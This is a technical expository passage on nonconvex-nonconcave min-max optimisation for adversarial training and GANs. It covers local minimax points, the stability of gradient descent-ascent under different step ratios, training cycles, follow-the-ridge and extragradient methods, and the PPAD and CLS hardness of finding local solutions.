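The attacker doesn't have to make the full reply, because moving about 0.21 times as far as the defender is enough to keep the harm from falling below 0. An attacker who must stay within 0.01 of y = 0 can offset only defender moves of up to about 0.048, so the range of defender moves that fail to help shrinks with the attacker's radius. In x² − y² the range doesn't shrink, because the locally worst harm is x² at every radius. For continuous f, this shrinking is the exact difference between the two definitions. Zhang and colleagues prove that a local minimax point of such an f is a local Nash equilibrium if and only if one neighbourhood of x* works for all the small attack radii in some sequence shrinking to zero.

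Jiang and Chen, in *Optimality Conditions for Nonsmooth Nonconvex-Nonconcave Min-Max Problems and Generative Adversarial Networks*, compute the worst-case loss in this game when x and y lie between −1 and 1. It is 5.25x² for |x| up to 0.4 and −x² + 5|x| − 1 for larger |x|, so (0,0) is also a global minimax point. Zhang and colleagues show that every local minimax point of an unconstrained quadratic game is also global, but they warn against treating such games as typical, so this example is a poor guide to neural networks.

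The game y² − 2xy, with x and y between −1 and 1, has no local minimax point. For a fixed defender, the harm curves upwards in y, so a local best attack must be at y = 1 or y = −1. If it is at y = 1, the harm is 1 − 2x, which the defender can lower by increasing x. No nearby attack can prevent this, because y = 1 is already the best attack in its neighbourhood. At x = 1, the harm is y² − 2y, which is lowest at y = 1, so y = 1 is no longer a local best attack. The same argument with the signs of x and y reversed rules out y = −1.

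Global minimax points still exist in this game. The worst-case loss is φ(x) = 1 + 2|x|, which is smallest at x = 0, where the attacks 1 and −1 tie. Moving to x = 0.1 lowers the loss from the attack at 1 to 0.8 but raises the loss from the attack at −1 to 1.2. The global definition includes this second attack, but the local one covers only attacks near y* = 1.

A global minimax point need not even be stationary. In the game 0.2xy − cos y, with x between −1 and 1 and y between −2π and 2π, the best defender is again x = 0, where the attacks y = π and y = −π both cause the maximum harm of 1. If the defender moves to x = 0.1, the harm from y = −π drops to 0.94, but the harm from y = π rises to 1.06. The slope in x is 0.2y, about 0.63 at (0, π) and −0.63 at (0, −π), so neither point is stationary, and gradient descent against either attack moves the defender away from x = 0.

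This game has a local Nash equilibrium at x = 1 and y ≈ −2.94. The attacker is at a local maximum, and the defender could reduce the loss only by increasing x, which is already at its upper limit. The loss there is about 0.39. The best attack on the same defender, at y ≈ 3.34, raises the loss to about 1.65, and no other defender in the game has a higher worst-case loss. A point can therefore pass the local tests, even the stronger Nash one, with the worst defender available. Jiang and Chen replace the 0.2 with 1 and let y range from −5 to 5, and the resulting game has no local minimax point.

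### When a global minimax point is also local

The last two games show that a global minimax point need not be a local minimax point, whereas in ordinary minimisation a global minimum is always a local minimum. This happens because the best attack can jump when the defender moves slightly, but the local definition only allows the attacker to make small moves.

Theorem 23 of Jin and colleagues shows that every global minimax point is a local minimax point if f is twice differentiable and two conditions hold for every defender x. The harm must be strongly concave in y near each local maximum, meaning that it curves downwards there at no less than some fixed rate in every direction, and every local maximum must also be a global maximum.

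The proof uses strong concavity to show that when the defender moves a little, the local maximum at y* shifts by a distance at most proportional to that move. The shifted point is still a local maximum, so by the other condition it is still a best attack. The locally worst harm near x* therefore equals φ, and x* minimises φ.

The game 0.2xy − cos y violates the condition on global maxima because its two local maxima in y have equal heights only when x = 0. In y² − 2xy, the best attacks lie at the ends of the interval, and the harm is convex in y rather than concave, as required.

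The theorem relies on assumptions that may not hold in adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues found that the loss took nearly equal values at the many local maxima around an image. If these values differ by at most η, the hilltop argument still shows that no small change of x* lowers the locally worst harm by more than η. But their measurements covered only the maxima that gradient ascent reached. The proof also assumes that the best attack lies inside the ball, not on its edge. Strong concavity fails for a policy attacker with flat directions in its weights.

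Jiang and Chen prove the same conclusion from a different assumption, which involves no derivatives. They require that f changes at a bounded rate, that each defender near x* has exactly one best attack, and that these best attacks all lie within a bounded region. The theorem still holds if f has lower local maxima in y, since the attacker never needs to use them. However, a policy attacker cannot satisfy this assumption if y is its weights. Swapping two different hidden units changes the weights but not the harm, so the best attack is not unique. So neither theorem guarantees that a game between two language models has a local minimax point.

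### Neighbouring definitions

Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff proposed the differential Stackelberg equilibrium in 2019, independently of Jin and colleagues. In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a choice and a follower replies. As Jin and colleagues describe it, the definition assumes that setting the attacker's slope to zero determines a reply r(x) to each nearby defender, and that f(x,r(x)) is differentiable. Authors usually guarantee these conditions by assuming B < 0, which makes the definition equivalent to that of a strict local minimax point.

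The function −x² + xy³ shows the difference. For any x other than 0, the attacker's slope, 3xy², is zero only at y = 0, which is not the attacker's best reply. Treating it as the best reply gives a harm of −x², which wrongly suggests that the defender gains by moving away from x = 0. The definition of Jin and colleagues handles this case because it uses the attacker's maximum rather than the point where the slope is zero.

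Zhang and colleagues loosen the definition of a local minimax point in another way by introducing local robust points, where each player guards against small changes by the other. At a local minimax point, only the defender does this, and the attacker only has to do well against x* itself. They show that local robust points are still stationary and include all local minimax points, and suggest using them for games without a fixed order of play.

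The extra points are of little use to a company releasing a model. For example, the origin is a local robust point of −x² + 5xy + y². With x fixed at 0, the attacker could increase the harm by moving y in either direction, but the defender could more than cancel the gain with a small change in x. Once the defender has committed to x, it can't make that change, so the harm at such a point may be less than the worst the attacker can do nearby.

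Research since 2025 has mostly extended the definition of Jin and colleagues. *A min-max reformulation and proximal algorithms* (2025) uses the g_ε form as its definition. *A Dual Method for Minimax Quadratic Programming* (2025) uses Dai and Zhang's version for coupled constraints, where the allowed attacks depend on the defender. This could happen if the defender includes an input filter and only prompts that pass it count as attacks.

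Ma and Ye give derivative tests for calm local minimax points in this setting. When the constraints are coupled, max-min can exceed min-max, which never happens without coupling.

Their second-order condition generalises the Schur complement. For every direction in which the defender can move without changing the locally worst harm to first order, the attacker must have a reply direction that makes the curvature along the combined move, corrected for the constraints, nonnegative. When there are no constraints and B < 0, the best such reply is the one already in the Schur complement.

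### Networks with kinks

The tests so far assume that f is smooth, but many networks are not. The slope of a rectified linear unit, for example, jumps where its input is 0. Jiang and Chen replace slopes with one-sided rates of change and show that a two-layer network of such units, followed by a smooth function, has a one-sided rate of change in every direction.

The attacker's first-order condition is that the harm has no positive rate of change in any allowed direction from y*. The defender's condition uses Clarke's generalised derivative, which is the largest rate of change in a given direction at points arbitrarily close to x*, with the attack held at y*. This derivative must not be negative in any allowed direction. Where f is smooth, both conditions reduce to the ordinary first-order conditions.

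The defender's condition has to be the weaker of the two because the attacker can respond to the defender's move. Take f(x,y) = −|x − y|, where the attacker tries to match the defender. The pair (0,0) is a local minimax point because the attacker can copy any small move and restore the harm to 0. If the attack stays fixed at 0, however, the harm is −|x|, which falls at a rate of 1 in both directions, so a test based on that rate would wrongly reject the pair. A test based on Clarke's derivative would not, because that derivative also takes nearby points into account and is +1 in both directions. Moving right from just left of 0 raises −|x|, as does moving left from just right of 0.

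Because of this leniency, some pairs that should fail also pass. For the function −|x| − y², the origin satisfies the same conditions, even though the defender can lower the harm by moving in either direction and no move by the attacker raises it again. The conditions are necessary but not sufficient, so they can only rule pairs out.

Jiang and Chen also give second-order conditions, but these require f to be Clarke regular near the pair, meaning that Clarke's derivative equals the ordinary one-sided rate. A function is not Clarke regular at a kink where its slope drops, as the slope of −|x| does at 0. A rectified linear unit produces such a kink whenever the next layer multiplies its output by a negative weight, so for many networks only the first-order test is available at a kink.

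## Where gradient training settles

Gradient training can converge to a point that is not a local minimax point. Where it converges depends on the algorithm, especially on how fast the attacker learns compared with the defender.

The basic algorithm is gradient descent-ascent (GDA). At each step it computes both players' slopes at the current pair and then updates

x ← x − (η/γ) ∇ₓf(x,y)

y ← y + η ∇ᵧf(x,y).

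Here ∇ₓf and ∇ᵧf are the slopes in x and y, η is a small step size, and γ is the ratio of the attacker's step to the defender's for the same slope. Jin and colleagues note that, for small η, this update is essentially the same as alternating one defender step with γ attacker steps. *The limits of min-max optimization algorithms* (Hsieh, Mertikopoulos and Cevher, 2020) mentions a popular GAN recipe with five discriminator steps for each generator step, which corresponds to γ = 5.

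With a fixed step size η, GDA stops only at a stationary pair, where both gradients are zero. Many training schedules shrink η, though, and if it shrinks fast enough, the networks stop changing wherever they are, even if the gradients there are not zero.

In the game sin(x + y), the outcome of training depends on the step ratio γ. Both slopes equal cos(x + y), so each step changes the sum s = x + y by η(1 − 1/γ)cos(s). If γ is above 1, s rises to a peak of the sine and the logged harm settles at 1, which is φ(x) for every defender. If γ is below 1, s moves to a trough and the logged harm settles at −1, although φ(x) is still 1. If γ equals 1, s never changes, so the logged harm stays constant while both players keep moving at a constant speed.

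### Stability near a stationary pair

To find out which stationary pairs attract GDA, start the run a small displacement u away from one and follow u. As before, A, B and C are the blocks of the Hessian for x alone, for y alone and for the two together. One step of GDA turns u into approximately (I + ηJ)u, where I is the identity matrix and the Jacobian J has the block rows

(−A/γ, −C/γ) and (Cᵀ, B).

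A number λ is an eigenvalue of J if J multiplies some nonzero displacement by λ. If λ is complex, its real part sets how fast the displacement grows or shrinks, and its imaginary part sets how fast it rotates. If every eigenvalue has a negative real part, the displacement shrinks to zero for small η, and the pair is linearly stable. If any eigenvalue has a positive real part, the pair is unstable and repels GDA. Jin and colleagues cite Daskalakis and Panageas's theorem that a run from a random starting point has zero probability of converging to an unstable pair if the slopes of f change at a bounded rate and η is small enough.

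With one variable for each player, there is no need to compute the eigenvalues. Both have negative real parts exactly when

B − A/γ < 0 and C² − AB > 0.

In the game f(x,y) = xy, the pair (0,0) is a Nash equilibrium, because neither player can change the harm while the other stays at 0. Yet GDA never settles there. A and B are 0 and C is 1, so the eigenvalues are ±i/√γ. Their real part is 0, so the motion is pure rotation around the origin. While x is positive, the attacker raises y, and while y is positive, the defender lowers x. Once x is negative, the attacker lowers y, and the cycle continues.

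In continuous time the players would circle forever. Finite steps overshoot the circle, so GDA spirals outwards. With γ = 1 and η = 0.1, the distance from the origin doubles about every 140 steps. If the players take turns, so that the attacker responds to the defender's new x, they keep circling without spiralling outwards or converging to the equilibrium.

### How the step ratio changes the outcome

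In the game −x² + 2xy − y²/2, the pair (0,0) is a strict local minimax point, since A = −2, B = −1 and C = 2 give a Schur complement of −2 + 4 = 2. The attacker's best reply to x is y = 2x, which makes the harm x², so the defender does best at x = 0. Under GDA, however, the attacker doesn't have time to reach its best reply. The point attracts GDA only if B − A/γ < 0, which here means −1 + 2/γ < 0, or γ > 2. At γ = 1 the eigenvalues are (1 ± i√7)/2, and the run spirals away because the defender gains by moving before the attacker has caught up. With a finite step size η, the threshold rises to 2 + 2η.

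The game x² + 2xy + y²/2 has the opposite problem. When x = 0, the harm is y²/2, so at (0,0) the attacker is at its worst choice and would gain by moving in either direction. GDA nevertheless converges to this point when γ is below 2, since A is now 2, B is 1 and the condition becomes 1 − 2/γ < 0. If the attacker moves to y = 0.1, the defender's slope is 0.2, so the defender lowers x. Once x falls below −0.05, the attacker's slope, 2x + y, turns negative and y decreases. A fast enough defender therefore prevents y from diverging. The logged harm settles at 0, although with the defender frozen at x = 0, an attacker with y = 10 would do a harm of 50.

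This pair would be a sensible solution if the attacker had to commit first. The defender's best reply to y is x = −y, which makes the harm −y²/2, so the attacker's best choice would be y = 0. With a slow attacker, GDA has solved the game for the wrong order of play. *Two-timescale Extragradient for Finding Local Minimax Points* (Chae, Kim and Kim, 2023) repeats a suggestion that the same mistake causes mode collapse, a common GAN failure in which the generator produces only a few kinds of sample.

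| Game | The pair (0,0) | Step ratios at which it attracts GDA |
|---|---|---|
| x² − y² | Local Nash equilibrium | All |
| −x² + 5xy − y² | Local minimax point, not a local Nash equilibrium | Above 1 |
| −x² + 2xy − y²/2 | Local minimax point, not a local Nash equilibrium | Above 2 |
| x² + 2xy + y²/2 | Attacker at a local minimum | Below 2 |
| xy | Nash equilibrium | None |

The first row holds generally. A stationary pair with A > 0 and B < 0 is a local Nash equilibrium, and it attracts GDA at every ratio.

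With more variables, GDA can settle at a pair that doesn't solve the game in either order of play. Jin and colleagues add two games, each with its own coordinates. The first is x² + 2xy + y²/2, and the second is −x²/2 + 2xy − y², whose origin is a local minimax point. At γ = 1, the origin of the combined game attracts GDA. It isn't a local minimax point, because the attacker could gain by moving in the first game's coordinates. It also doesn't solve the game for an attacker who commits first, because the defender could lower the harm by moving in the second game's coordinates while the attack stayed fixed.

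### An attacker that moves much faster

Both examples behave properly once γ is large. Jin and colleagues prove in Theorem 28 that, as γ grows without limit, the pairs that attract GDA are exactly the strict local minimax points, except possibly for some stationary pairs at which B is degenerate. B is degenerate when it has an eigenvalue of 0, which means that the harm has no curvature in at least one of the attacker's directions.

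The proof is based on how the eigenvalues of J change as γ grows. If B is not degenerate, they split into two groups. One group approaches the eigenvalues of B and describes the attacker's climb while the defender hardly moves. The other approaches −μ/γ, where μ ranges over the eigenvalues of the Schur complement, and describes the defender's slow descent while the attacker keeps adjusting to it. If B < 0 and the Schur complement is positive, which is the test for a strict local minimax point, all the eigenvalues have negative real parts once γ is large enough.

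Chae and colleagues also cite a sharper result by Fiez and Ratliff. A stationary pair at which B is not degenerate is a strict local minimax point if and only if it attracts GDA at every ratio above some finite threshold, which depends on the curvature at that pair. When each player has one variable and A is negative, the threshold is A/B. If A is −2 and B is −0.001, the attacker's step must be more than 2,000 times the defender's. Jin and colleagues show that for any fixed γ there is a game with a strict local minimax point that GDA does not settle at. They suggest thinking of the limit as a run in which γ rises very slowly. The theorem applies only near a stationary pair, so it doesn't guarantee that a run will come near one.

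The exception for degenerate pairs is a large one for neural networks, because an overparameterised attacker has flat directions that make B degenerate at every stationary pair. For such an attacker, Theorem 28 leaves open whether a pair that attracts GDA is a local minimax point, and whether a local minimax point attracts GDA.

Chae and colleagues show that in the degenerate case, besides the two groups above, some eigenvalues come in pairs close to ±iσ/√γ, where σ measures how strongly the defender's slopes change when the attacker moves in a flat direction. These pairs produce rotation, as in the game xy, where the harm is flat in y only when the defender is at x = 0. Chae and colleagues also prove that, for small steps and a large enough ratio, GDA from a random starting point has zero probability of converging to certain degenerate local minimax points. The origin of xy behaves the same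 way, and making the attacker faster doesn't help.

Some flat directions cause no problems. Rescaling an attacker's hidden units, for example, leaves the harm unchanged against every defender, so σ is 0 in that direction and the run can drift along it without affecting either player. A flat direction causes problems when moving the attacker along it leaves the harm unchanged against the current defender but would change it against nearby defenders.

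### Cycles that trap training

A run may also never approach a stationary pair. Hsieh and colleagues study a family of algorithms that use noisy gradients and slowly shrinking steps. The family includes GDA, variants in which the players take turns or one takes several steps at a time, and the extragradient method, which takes a trial step and uses the gradients there to make the actual move. When these algorithms minimise a single function, they converge to its stationary points. In a min-max game, Hsieh and colleagues prove only that the algorithms converge to a set on which the continuous-time motion keeps returning almost to where it has been, such as a cycle. If a cycle attracts the continuous-time motion, a run that starts nearby converges to it with probability arbitrarily close to 1, provided the steps are small enough.

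Their simplest example adds a small term to xy:

f(x,y) = xy + 0.01(y²/2 − y⁴/4).

The only stationary pair is (0,0), where the attacker is at a local minimum, so the game has no local minimax point. The origin repels GDA, and a cycle close to the circle of radius 1.15 attracts it from inside and outside. The extragradient method converges for the game xy, but here it gets stuck on the same cycle. Changing the step ratio doesn't help, since the origin repels GDA at every ratio.

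The run repeatedly passes through x = 0, where the worst-case loss (the harm from the best attack) is only 0.0025, the lowest in the game. It then continues to x ≈ ±1.15, where the worst-case loss is about 4.3. The logged harm swings only between about −0.67 and 0.67, well below the 4.3 that the best attack could cause.

Averaging the weights over the run, a common way to steady training, can hide such a cycle. Hsieh and colleagues find that the averages can converge to pairs that are not stationary points. In their examples, they report similar failures for several methods that use second derivatives and for Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each weight.

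In another of their examples, a cycle that repels nearby runs surrounds a stable stationary pair near (0.08, 0.4), so a run that starts outside the cycle is very unlikely to reach the pair. The harm is

f(x,y) = x(y − 0.45) + ψ(x) − ψ(y), with ψ(z) = z²/4 − z⁴/2 + z⁶/6.

The pair that Hsieh and colleagues call desirable would not be so for a defender who has to commit first. The second derivative in y is about 0.37 there, so the attacker is at a local minimum of the function it is trying to maximize, as in x² + 2xy + y²/2. The pair attracts GDA with equal steps only because the defender reacts quickly. By the same test as before, it would repel GDA if the attacker's step were more than roughly 1.25 times the defender's.

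These games have two variables, and Hsieh and colleagues leave open whether such cycles occur in real GAN training. They call their examples a caution, not proof that these cycles are the main cause of GAN failures.

### What GAN runs have reached

Berard, Gidel and colleagues (2019), in *A Closer Look at the Optimization Landscapes of Generative Adversarial Networks*, measured the slopes and curvature at the end of real training runs. They trained GANs with the WGAN-GP loss, which adds a penalty on the discriminator's slope to the Wasserstein GAN loss, and with the non-saturating loss. The non-saturating game is not exactly zero-sum, because the generator has its own objective. The data were 10,000 samples from a mixture of two normal distributions on a line, the MNIST handwritten digits, and the CIFAR10 photographs. The networks ranged from a single hidden layer for the mixture to a large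 residual network for CIFAR10. For the main results, they used extragradient training, combined with Adam on the two image datasets, with different step sizes for the generator and discriminator.

For each setting, Berard and colleagues examined the weights that had performed best during training. They used the size of the gradients to judge whether this point was nearly stationary, and the eigenvalues of the Jacobian to judge whether it was stable and how much the players rotated around it. The eigenvalues of each player's own Hessian showed whether that player was at a local optimum with the other held fixed.

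The slopes were small in every setting, so the runs had come close to stationary pairs. Most of these pairs looked stable, but in at least one setting some eigenvalues had the wrong sign for stability, even though the generator performed about as well as at a stable pair. Eigenvalues with large imaginary parts showed that the players rotate around these pairs in practice, much as they do in the toy games. Plain gradient descent gave unstable results on the mixture data, possibly because of this rotation.

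In all the settings, the generator was at a saddle point of its own loss rather than a local minimum, so it could have improved against the frozen discriminator by moving in some directions. None of the runs had therefore reached a local Nash equilibrium, which agrees with what Farnia and Ozdaglar found by freezing the discriminator. Berard and colleagues compare this to a ball on a saddle that rotates fast enough to keep the ball from rolling off.

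A generator at a saddle could still be at a local minimax point, because A may have negative eigenvalues there as long as the Schur complement has none. Berard and colleagues didn't compute the Schur complement, so their results don't show whether most of the runs reached such a point. The CIFAR10 run with the non-saturating loss did not, because its discriminator was also at a saddle, and a local minimax point requires the discriminator to be at a local best reply.

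They computed only the eigenvalues of largest magnitude. One negative eigenvalue rules out a local minimum, but a pair that looks stable on this evidence could still have a small eigenvalue with the wrong sign. Defenders and attackers in adversarial training may also behave differently from generators and discriminators.

### Descent against a nearly best attack

The cycles above arise because the attacker responds too slowly or in the wrong direction. Jin and colleagues instead analyse a procedure in which the attacker finds an attack within ε of the worst case before every defender step, so that f(x,y) ≥ φ(x) − ε. The defender then takes one gradient step against that attack. After T + 1 steps, the procedure returns one of the defenders it passed through, chosen at random.

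In the game (x − y)², with x and y between −1 and 1, the players cycle forever if each always plays a full best reply. Under this procedure, with exact best attacks, the defender's x moves to 0 and then stays within about 2η of it, because the defender takes small steps instead of jumping all the way to the attacker's last position.

For the general result, f may change by at most L per unit of distance and its slopes by at most ℓ. The worst-case loss φ can have kinks, so Theorem 31 uses a smoothed version of it,

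φ̃(x) = min over x′ of φ(x′) + ℓ‖x − x′‖².

If the step size is c/√(T + 1) for some constant c, the returned defender x̄ satisfies

E‖∇φ̃(x̄)‖² ≤ 2[φ̃(x₀) − min φ + ℓL²c²] / (c√(T + 1)) + 4ℓε,

where x₀ is the starting defender and E is the average over the random choice of x̄. A small slope of φ̃ at x̄ means that x̄ is close to a defender at which φ itself is nearly stationary.

Quadrupling the number of training steps halves the first term if c stays the same. The term 4ℓε does not shrink with T, because an attacker that keeps missing the worst case by ε keeps giving the defender slightly wrong directions. The slope of φ̃ can never exceed L, so the bound is informative only if ε is below L²/(4ℓ). If L is 1 and ℓ is 10, for example, the attacker must always come within 0.025 of the worst case, but an attacker stuck on the lower hill of the curve g from the first section misses it by 27.

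Even with a perfect attacker, the theorem shows only that φ is nearly stationary, not that it is small. In the game sin(x + y), for example, φ is constant at 1, the highest possible harm.

The theorem fits perturbation attackers better than policy attackers, because perturbation attackers start afresh against a fixed defender, while policy attackers train gradually, which looks more like GDA. For perturbation attackers, ε is small if the maxima that Mądry and colleagues found are as high as any others.

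### Algorithms that target local minimax points

Two approaches change the update rule itself. Follow-the-ridge, which Wang, Zhang and Ba (2019) introduced in *On Solving Minimax Optimization Locally*, adds a correction to the attacker's step. Writing ηₓ and ηᵧ for the two step sizes, the update is

x ← x − ηₓ∇ₓf

y ← y + ηᵧ∇ᵧf + ηₓB⁻¹Cᵀ∇ₓf.

The ridge is the set of pairs at which the attacker's slope is zero. When the defender moves, the last term corrects the attacker's position to keep it on the ridge, to first order. In −x² + 2xy − y²/2, the correction moves y twice as far as x, matching the best reply y = 2x. The attacker no longer lags, and the run converges even with equal step sizes. Near any stationary pair with invertible B, the correction separates the two players' motions, so one depends on B and the other on the Schur complement. Both matrices have real eigenvalues, so the rotation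 disappears.

Wang and colleagues prove that the method converges to local minimax points and only to them, and they report better convergence in GAN training than with other recent methods. The guarantee is local and requires suitable step sizes. The correction also requires inverting B, which is the main obstacle for large networks. B has as many rows as the attacker has weights, and it can't be inverted if the attacker has flat directions. In the nearly bilinear game of Hsieh and colleagues, B passes through 0 at y ≈ ±0.58, where the correction is undefined.

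Researchers still use the method for smaller problems. *Generative modeling using evolved quantum Boltzmann machines* (2025) proposes it for training a quantum generative model, using formulas for the second derivatives that the correction needs.

The two-timescale extragradient method of Chae and colleagues needs only gradients. It takes a trial GDA step, computes the gradients there, and uses them to update the original pair, with a larger step for the attacker than for the defender. On xy with equal steps and η = 0.1, GDA spirals outward, while the extragradient method spirals inward, halving the distance from the origin about every 140 steps.

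The method can also reach degenerate local minimax points that GDA avoids. For these, Chae and colleagues use a restricted Schur complement, which considers only the defender moves that the attacker cannot answer, to first order, by moving in a flat direction. At a calm local minimax point, this restricted complement has no negative eigenvalues. Under their assumptions, a pair that passes this test and has B ≤ 0 attracts the method when the step ratio is large enough and the step size is in a suitable range below 1/L, where L now bounds how fast the slopes of f change. They prove that, for a large enough ratio and step sizes below about 0.62/L, the method has zero probability of converging from a random start to a given stationary pair that clearly fails the test.

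The step size also has a lower limit, which depends on curvature at the final pair and is hard to compute. Zhang and colleagues likewise find that extragradient methods need two different step sizes to reach local minimax points in general, and that one of them cannot be arbitrarily small. Guaranteeing convergence from distant starting points requires special structure in f.

The assumptions also exclude many games between two networks. Chae and colleagues require either B or the restricted Schur complement to be invertible. Neither is invertible if the hidden units of both networks can be rescaled without changing the output, because each player can then move in directions that don't affect the payoff. Policy attackers also have noisy slopes, because they estimate them from sampled conversations. Hsieh and colleagues point out that noise can stop extragradient methods from converging even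 on bilinear games such as xy, unless the algorithm reduces the noise or adjusts its step sizes. In 2023 Chae and colleagues posed as an open problem whether any method that uses only slopes converges to local minimax points and nowhere else.

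## The cost of finding a local solution

In the worst case, no gradient method can efficiently find even a stationary point of a nonconvex-nonconcave game, and local minimax points are harder to find. The proofs for games in which the attacker and defender choose independently date from 2026.

The theorems concern approximate stationary points. A pair (x,y) is ε-approximately stationary if, for every allowed x′ and y′,

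∇ₓf(x,y)·(x′ − x) ≥ −ε and ∇ᵧf(x,y)·(y′ − y) ≤ ε.

Each product estimates, using only the slopes at (x,y), how much the harm would change if one player moved to x′ or y′. The condition holds when neither player would gain more than ε by this estimate. Every local minimax point satisfies it, even with ε = 0. Many other pairs also satisfy it, such as (0,0) in the game y² − 2xy, where the attacker is at a local minimum of the harm.

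That game has no local minimax point when x and y lie between −1 and 1, but every smooth game whose allowed choices form a box has a stationary point. Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis (2020), in *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization*, derive this from Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which says that any continuous map from a box to itself leaves at least one point unmoved. With one variable, the map's graph starts on or above the diagonal and ends on or below it, so it must meet the diagonal somewhere. The map here takes one step of GDA and, if the step leaves the box, moves each player back to the nearest allowed choice. The stationary points are exactly the pairs that this map doesn't move. Without the box, a game may have no stationary point, as in x − y, where both players keep moving forever.

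Daskalakis and colleagues state their results for a closely related target, a pair at which neither player can gain more than ε by moving up to a distance δ while the other stays put. If δ is below √(2ε/L), where L bounds how fast the slopes of f change, curvature can change the harm by at most Lδ²/2. This is less than ε, so only the slopes matter and a solution always exists. In the game sin(x + y), for example, an attacker at a trough of the sine gains only about 0.001 by moving 0.05. The trough therefore counts as a solution for ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, even though the attacker is doing as badly as possible there. If δ is as large as the whole allowed set, a solution may not exist, and deciding whether one does is NP-hard.

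### Why minimisation is cheap

Finding a stationary point of a single function is much easier. If the function's slope changes by at most L per unit of distance, a gradient step of 1/L times the slope lowers the function by at least the squared slope divided by 2L. While the slope exceeds ε, each step therefore lowers the function by at least ε²/(2L). If the function's values span a range R, at most 2LR/ε² such steps are possible, or 20,000 when L = R = 1 and ε = 0.01. This bound depends on the number of weights only through L and R. *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2026) also gives 1/ε² as the standard order for the number of steps when there are constraints.

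The argument needs a quantity that falls at every step, but in a game the defender's steps lower f and the attacker's steps raise it. Daskalakis and colleagues illustrate the difference between minimisation and a game with long paths on which every move benefits the player who makes it. If both players minimise f, its value falls with every move, so it shows how far along the path the players are, and the path can never return to its start. If one player maximises f, the same few values can recur along the whole path, and the path can close into a loop, as in the cycles of GDA.

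### The end of the line

PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution but for which nobody knows a fast algorithm. Its model problem, end-of-the-line, has 2ᴺ places joined by one-way roads, with at most one road into each place and at most one out. The roads form separate lines and loops. The map is too large to write down, but two short programs compute the places before and after any given place. The task is to find any other place where a line begins or ends, given one place where a line begins.

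Such a place must exist, because a line that begins must also end. Following the roads will eventually reach it, but for N = 100 the line can be about 10³⁰ places long. No known method runs in time polynomial in the size of the two programs, though nobody has proved that such a method is impossible.

A problem belongs to PPAD if a fast translation turns it into end-of-the-line. It is PPAD-hard if a fast translation turns end-of-the-line into it, and PPAD-complete if both hold. Finding an approximate Brouwer fixed point is PPAD-complete, and so is finding a Nash equilibrium in finite two-player games that need not be zero-sum. "PPAD = P" means that every problem in PPAD has a fast algorithm, which would follow from a fast algorithm for any one PPAD-hard problem.

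### Players with a joint constraint

Daskalakis and colleagues proved that finding an approximate local solution is PPAD-complete when a joint constraint makes the choices open to one player depend on what the other has chosen. They also proved that any algorithm that learns about f only by evaluating it and its gradient may need exponentially many evaluations.

The constraint is essential to the proof. With the sign converted, the known proofs of this kind use a harm of the form

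f(x,y) = F(x)·(y − x)

and force x and y to stay close together. The attacker's uphill direction is F(x). The defender's downhill direction is also F(x), apart from an error that vanishes as x approaches y. Both players therefore drift the same way, and they stop only where F no longer pushes them anywhere inside the box. Finding such a point, which solves what mathematicians call a variational inequality, is PPAD-hard even for some linear F. *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints* (2024) gives a simpler proof and shows that the problem remains PPAD-hard for bilinear f if the two players have different constraints.

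These results have little bearing on standard adversarial training, where the ball of allowed perturbations does not depend on the defender's weights. For a fixed x, the harm F(x)·(y − x) is linear in y and therefore concave. Without the joint constraint, polynomially many evaluations are enough for games that are concave in y.

### Independent players

Bernasconi and Castiglioni (2026) showed in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* that finding an approximate stationary point is still PPAD-hard when each player may choose any point of the hypercube [0,1]ᵈ, regardless of the other's choice.

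Bernasconi and Castiglioni prove the result by encoding a PPAD-complete problem called Pure-Circuit. It consists of logic gates whose outputs can feed back into earlier gates, and the task is to label every node 0, 1 or "undefined" without violating any gate. Proofs of such results for other games usually make one player imitate the other. This fails in a zero-sum game, because if one player gains by matching its opponent, the opponent gains by avoiding the match.

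In their game, each node has one set of variables for the defender and another for the attacker. The node counts as 1 if the two sets are far apart and as 0 if they are close. The harm is the sum of one term per node, designed so that the players' slopes push the variables apart when the gate requires a 1 and together when it requires a 0.

A node's variables also affect the gates that the node feeds, so the players have reasons to move them that are unrelated to the node's own gate. To cancel this unwanted push, the construction gives each node n copies of its variables and adds a correction of a different size to each copy. The push grows only like log n, and the range of corrections can grow faster, so some copies have a correction of nearly the right size.

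The other difficulty is that some stationary pairs violate a gate because the variables are close together when the gate requires a 1. By Brouwer's theorem, every harm function of the form Bernasconi and Castiglioni need has such pairs. They therefore make these pairs hard to find by building a variational inequality into every node. Every stationary point then gives either a valid labelling of the circuit or a solution to the variational inequality. Both problems are PPAD-hard, so an algorithm that found stationary points quickly would show that PPAD = P.

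Their f is complicated, but two papers from June 2026 independently show that finding a local solution is also hard for quadratic f. *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2026) proves PPAD-hardness even when no variable is squared and each variable appears in at most three terms. In the small quadratic games of the earlier sections, finding a stationary point takes a line of algebra because the slopes are linear. In a box, however, any variable may lie at one of its bounds instead of where the slope is zero, and with thousands of variables there are too many combinations of bounds to try.

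The other paper is *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* (Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues, 2026), which also covers finite games between two teams whose members share a goal but randomise independently. Linear programming finds an equilibrium in polynomial time when each team has one player, but the problem is PPAD-complete when each team has two. Anagnostides and colleagues mention training with several classifiers or several attackers as an application of team games.

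### A bound on the number of evaluations

PPAD-hardness rules out a polynomial-time algorithm only if PPAD does not equal P. In May 2026, Bernasconi and colleagues removed this condition for algorithms that learn about f only by evaluating it and its gradients, as GDA and the extragradient method do. They add a gate to the circuit whose behaviour an algorithm can determine only by querying one input at a time. Any such algorithm then needs a number of evaluations that grows exponentially with d, even if ε shrinks only polynomially and the algorithm can do unlimited computation between evaluations.

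Here, "exponential" means only that the number of evaluations is at least 2 raised to some fixed power of d, and that power may be small. The theorem therefore doesn't give the number of steps a network of a given size would need.

In *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (October 2026), Kalavasis, Patsilinakos and colleagues studied games in which each player controls one variable. They prove that finding a pair that a GDA step moves by less than ε is CLS-hard. CLS consists of the problems in both PPAD and PLS, a class of local-search problems in which every step improves some score. Unless every problem in CLS can be solved in polynomial time, no method can find such pairs in time polynomial in the number of digits of accuracy.

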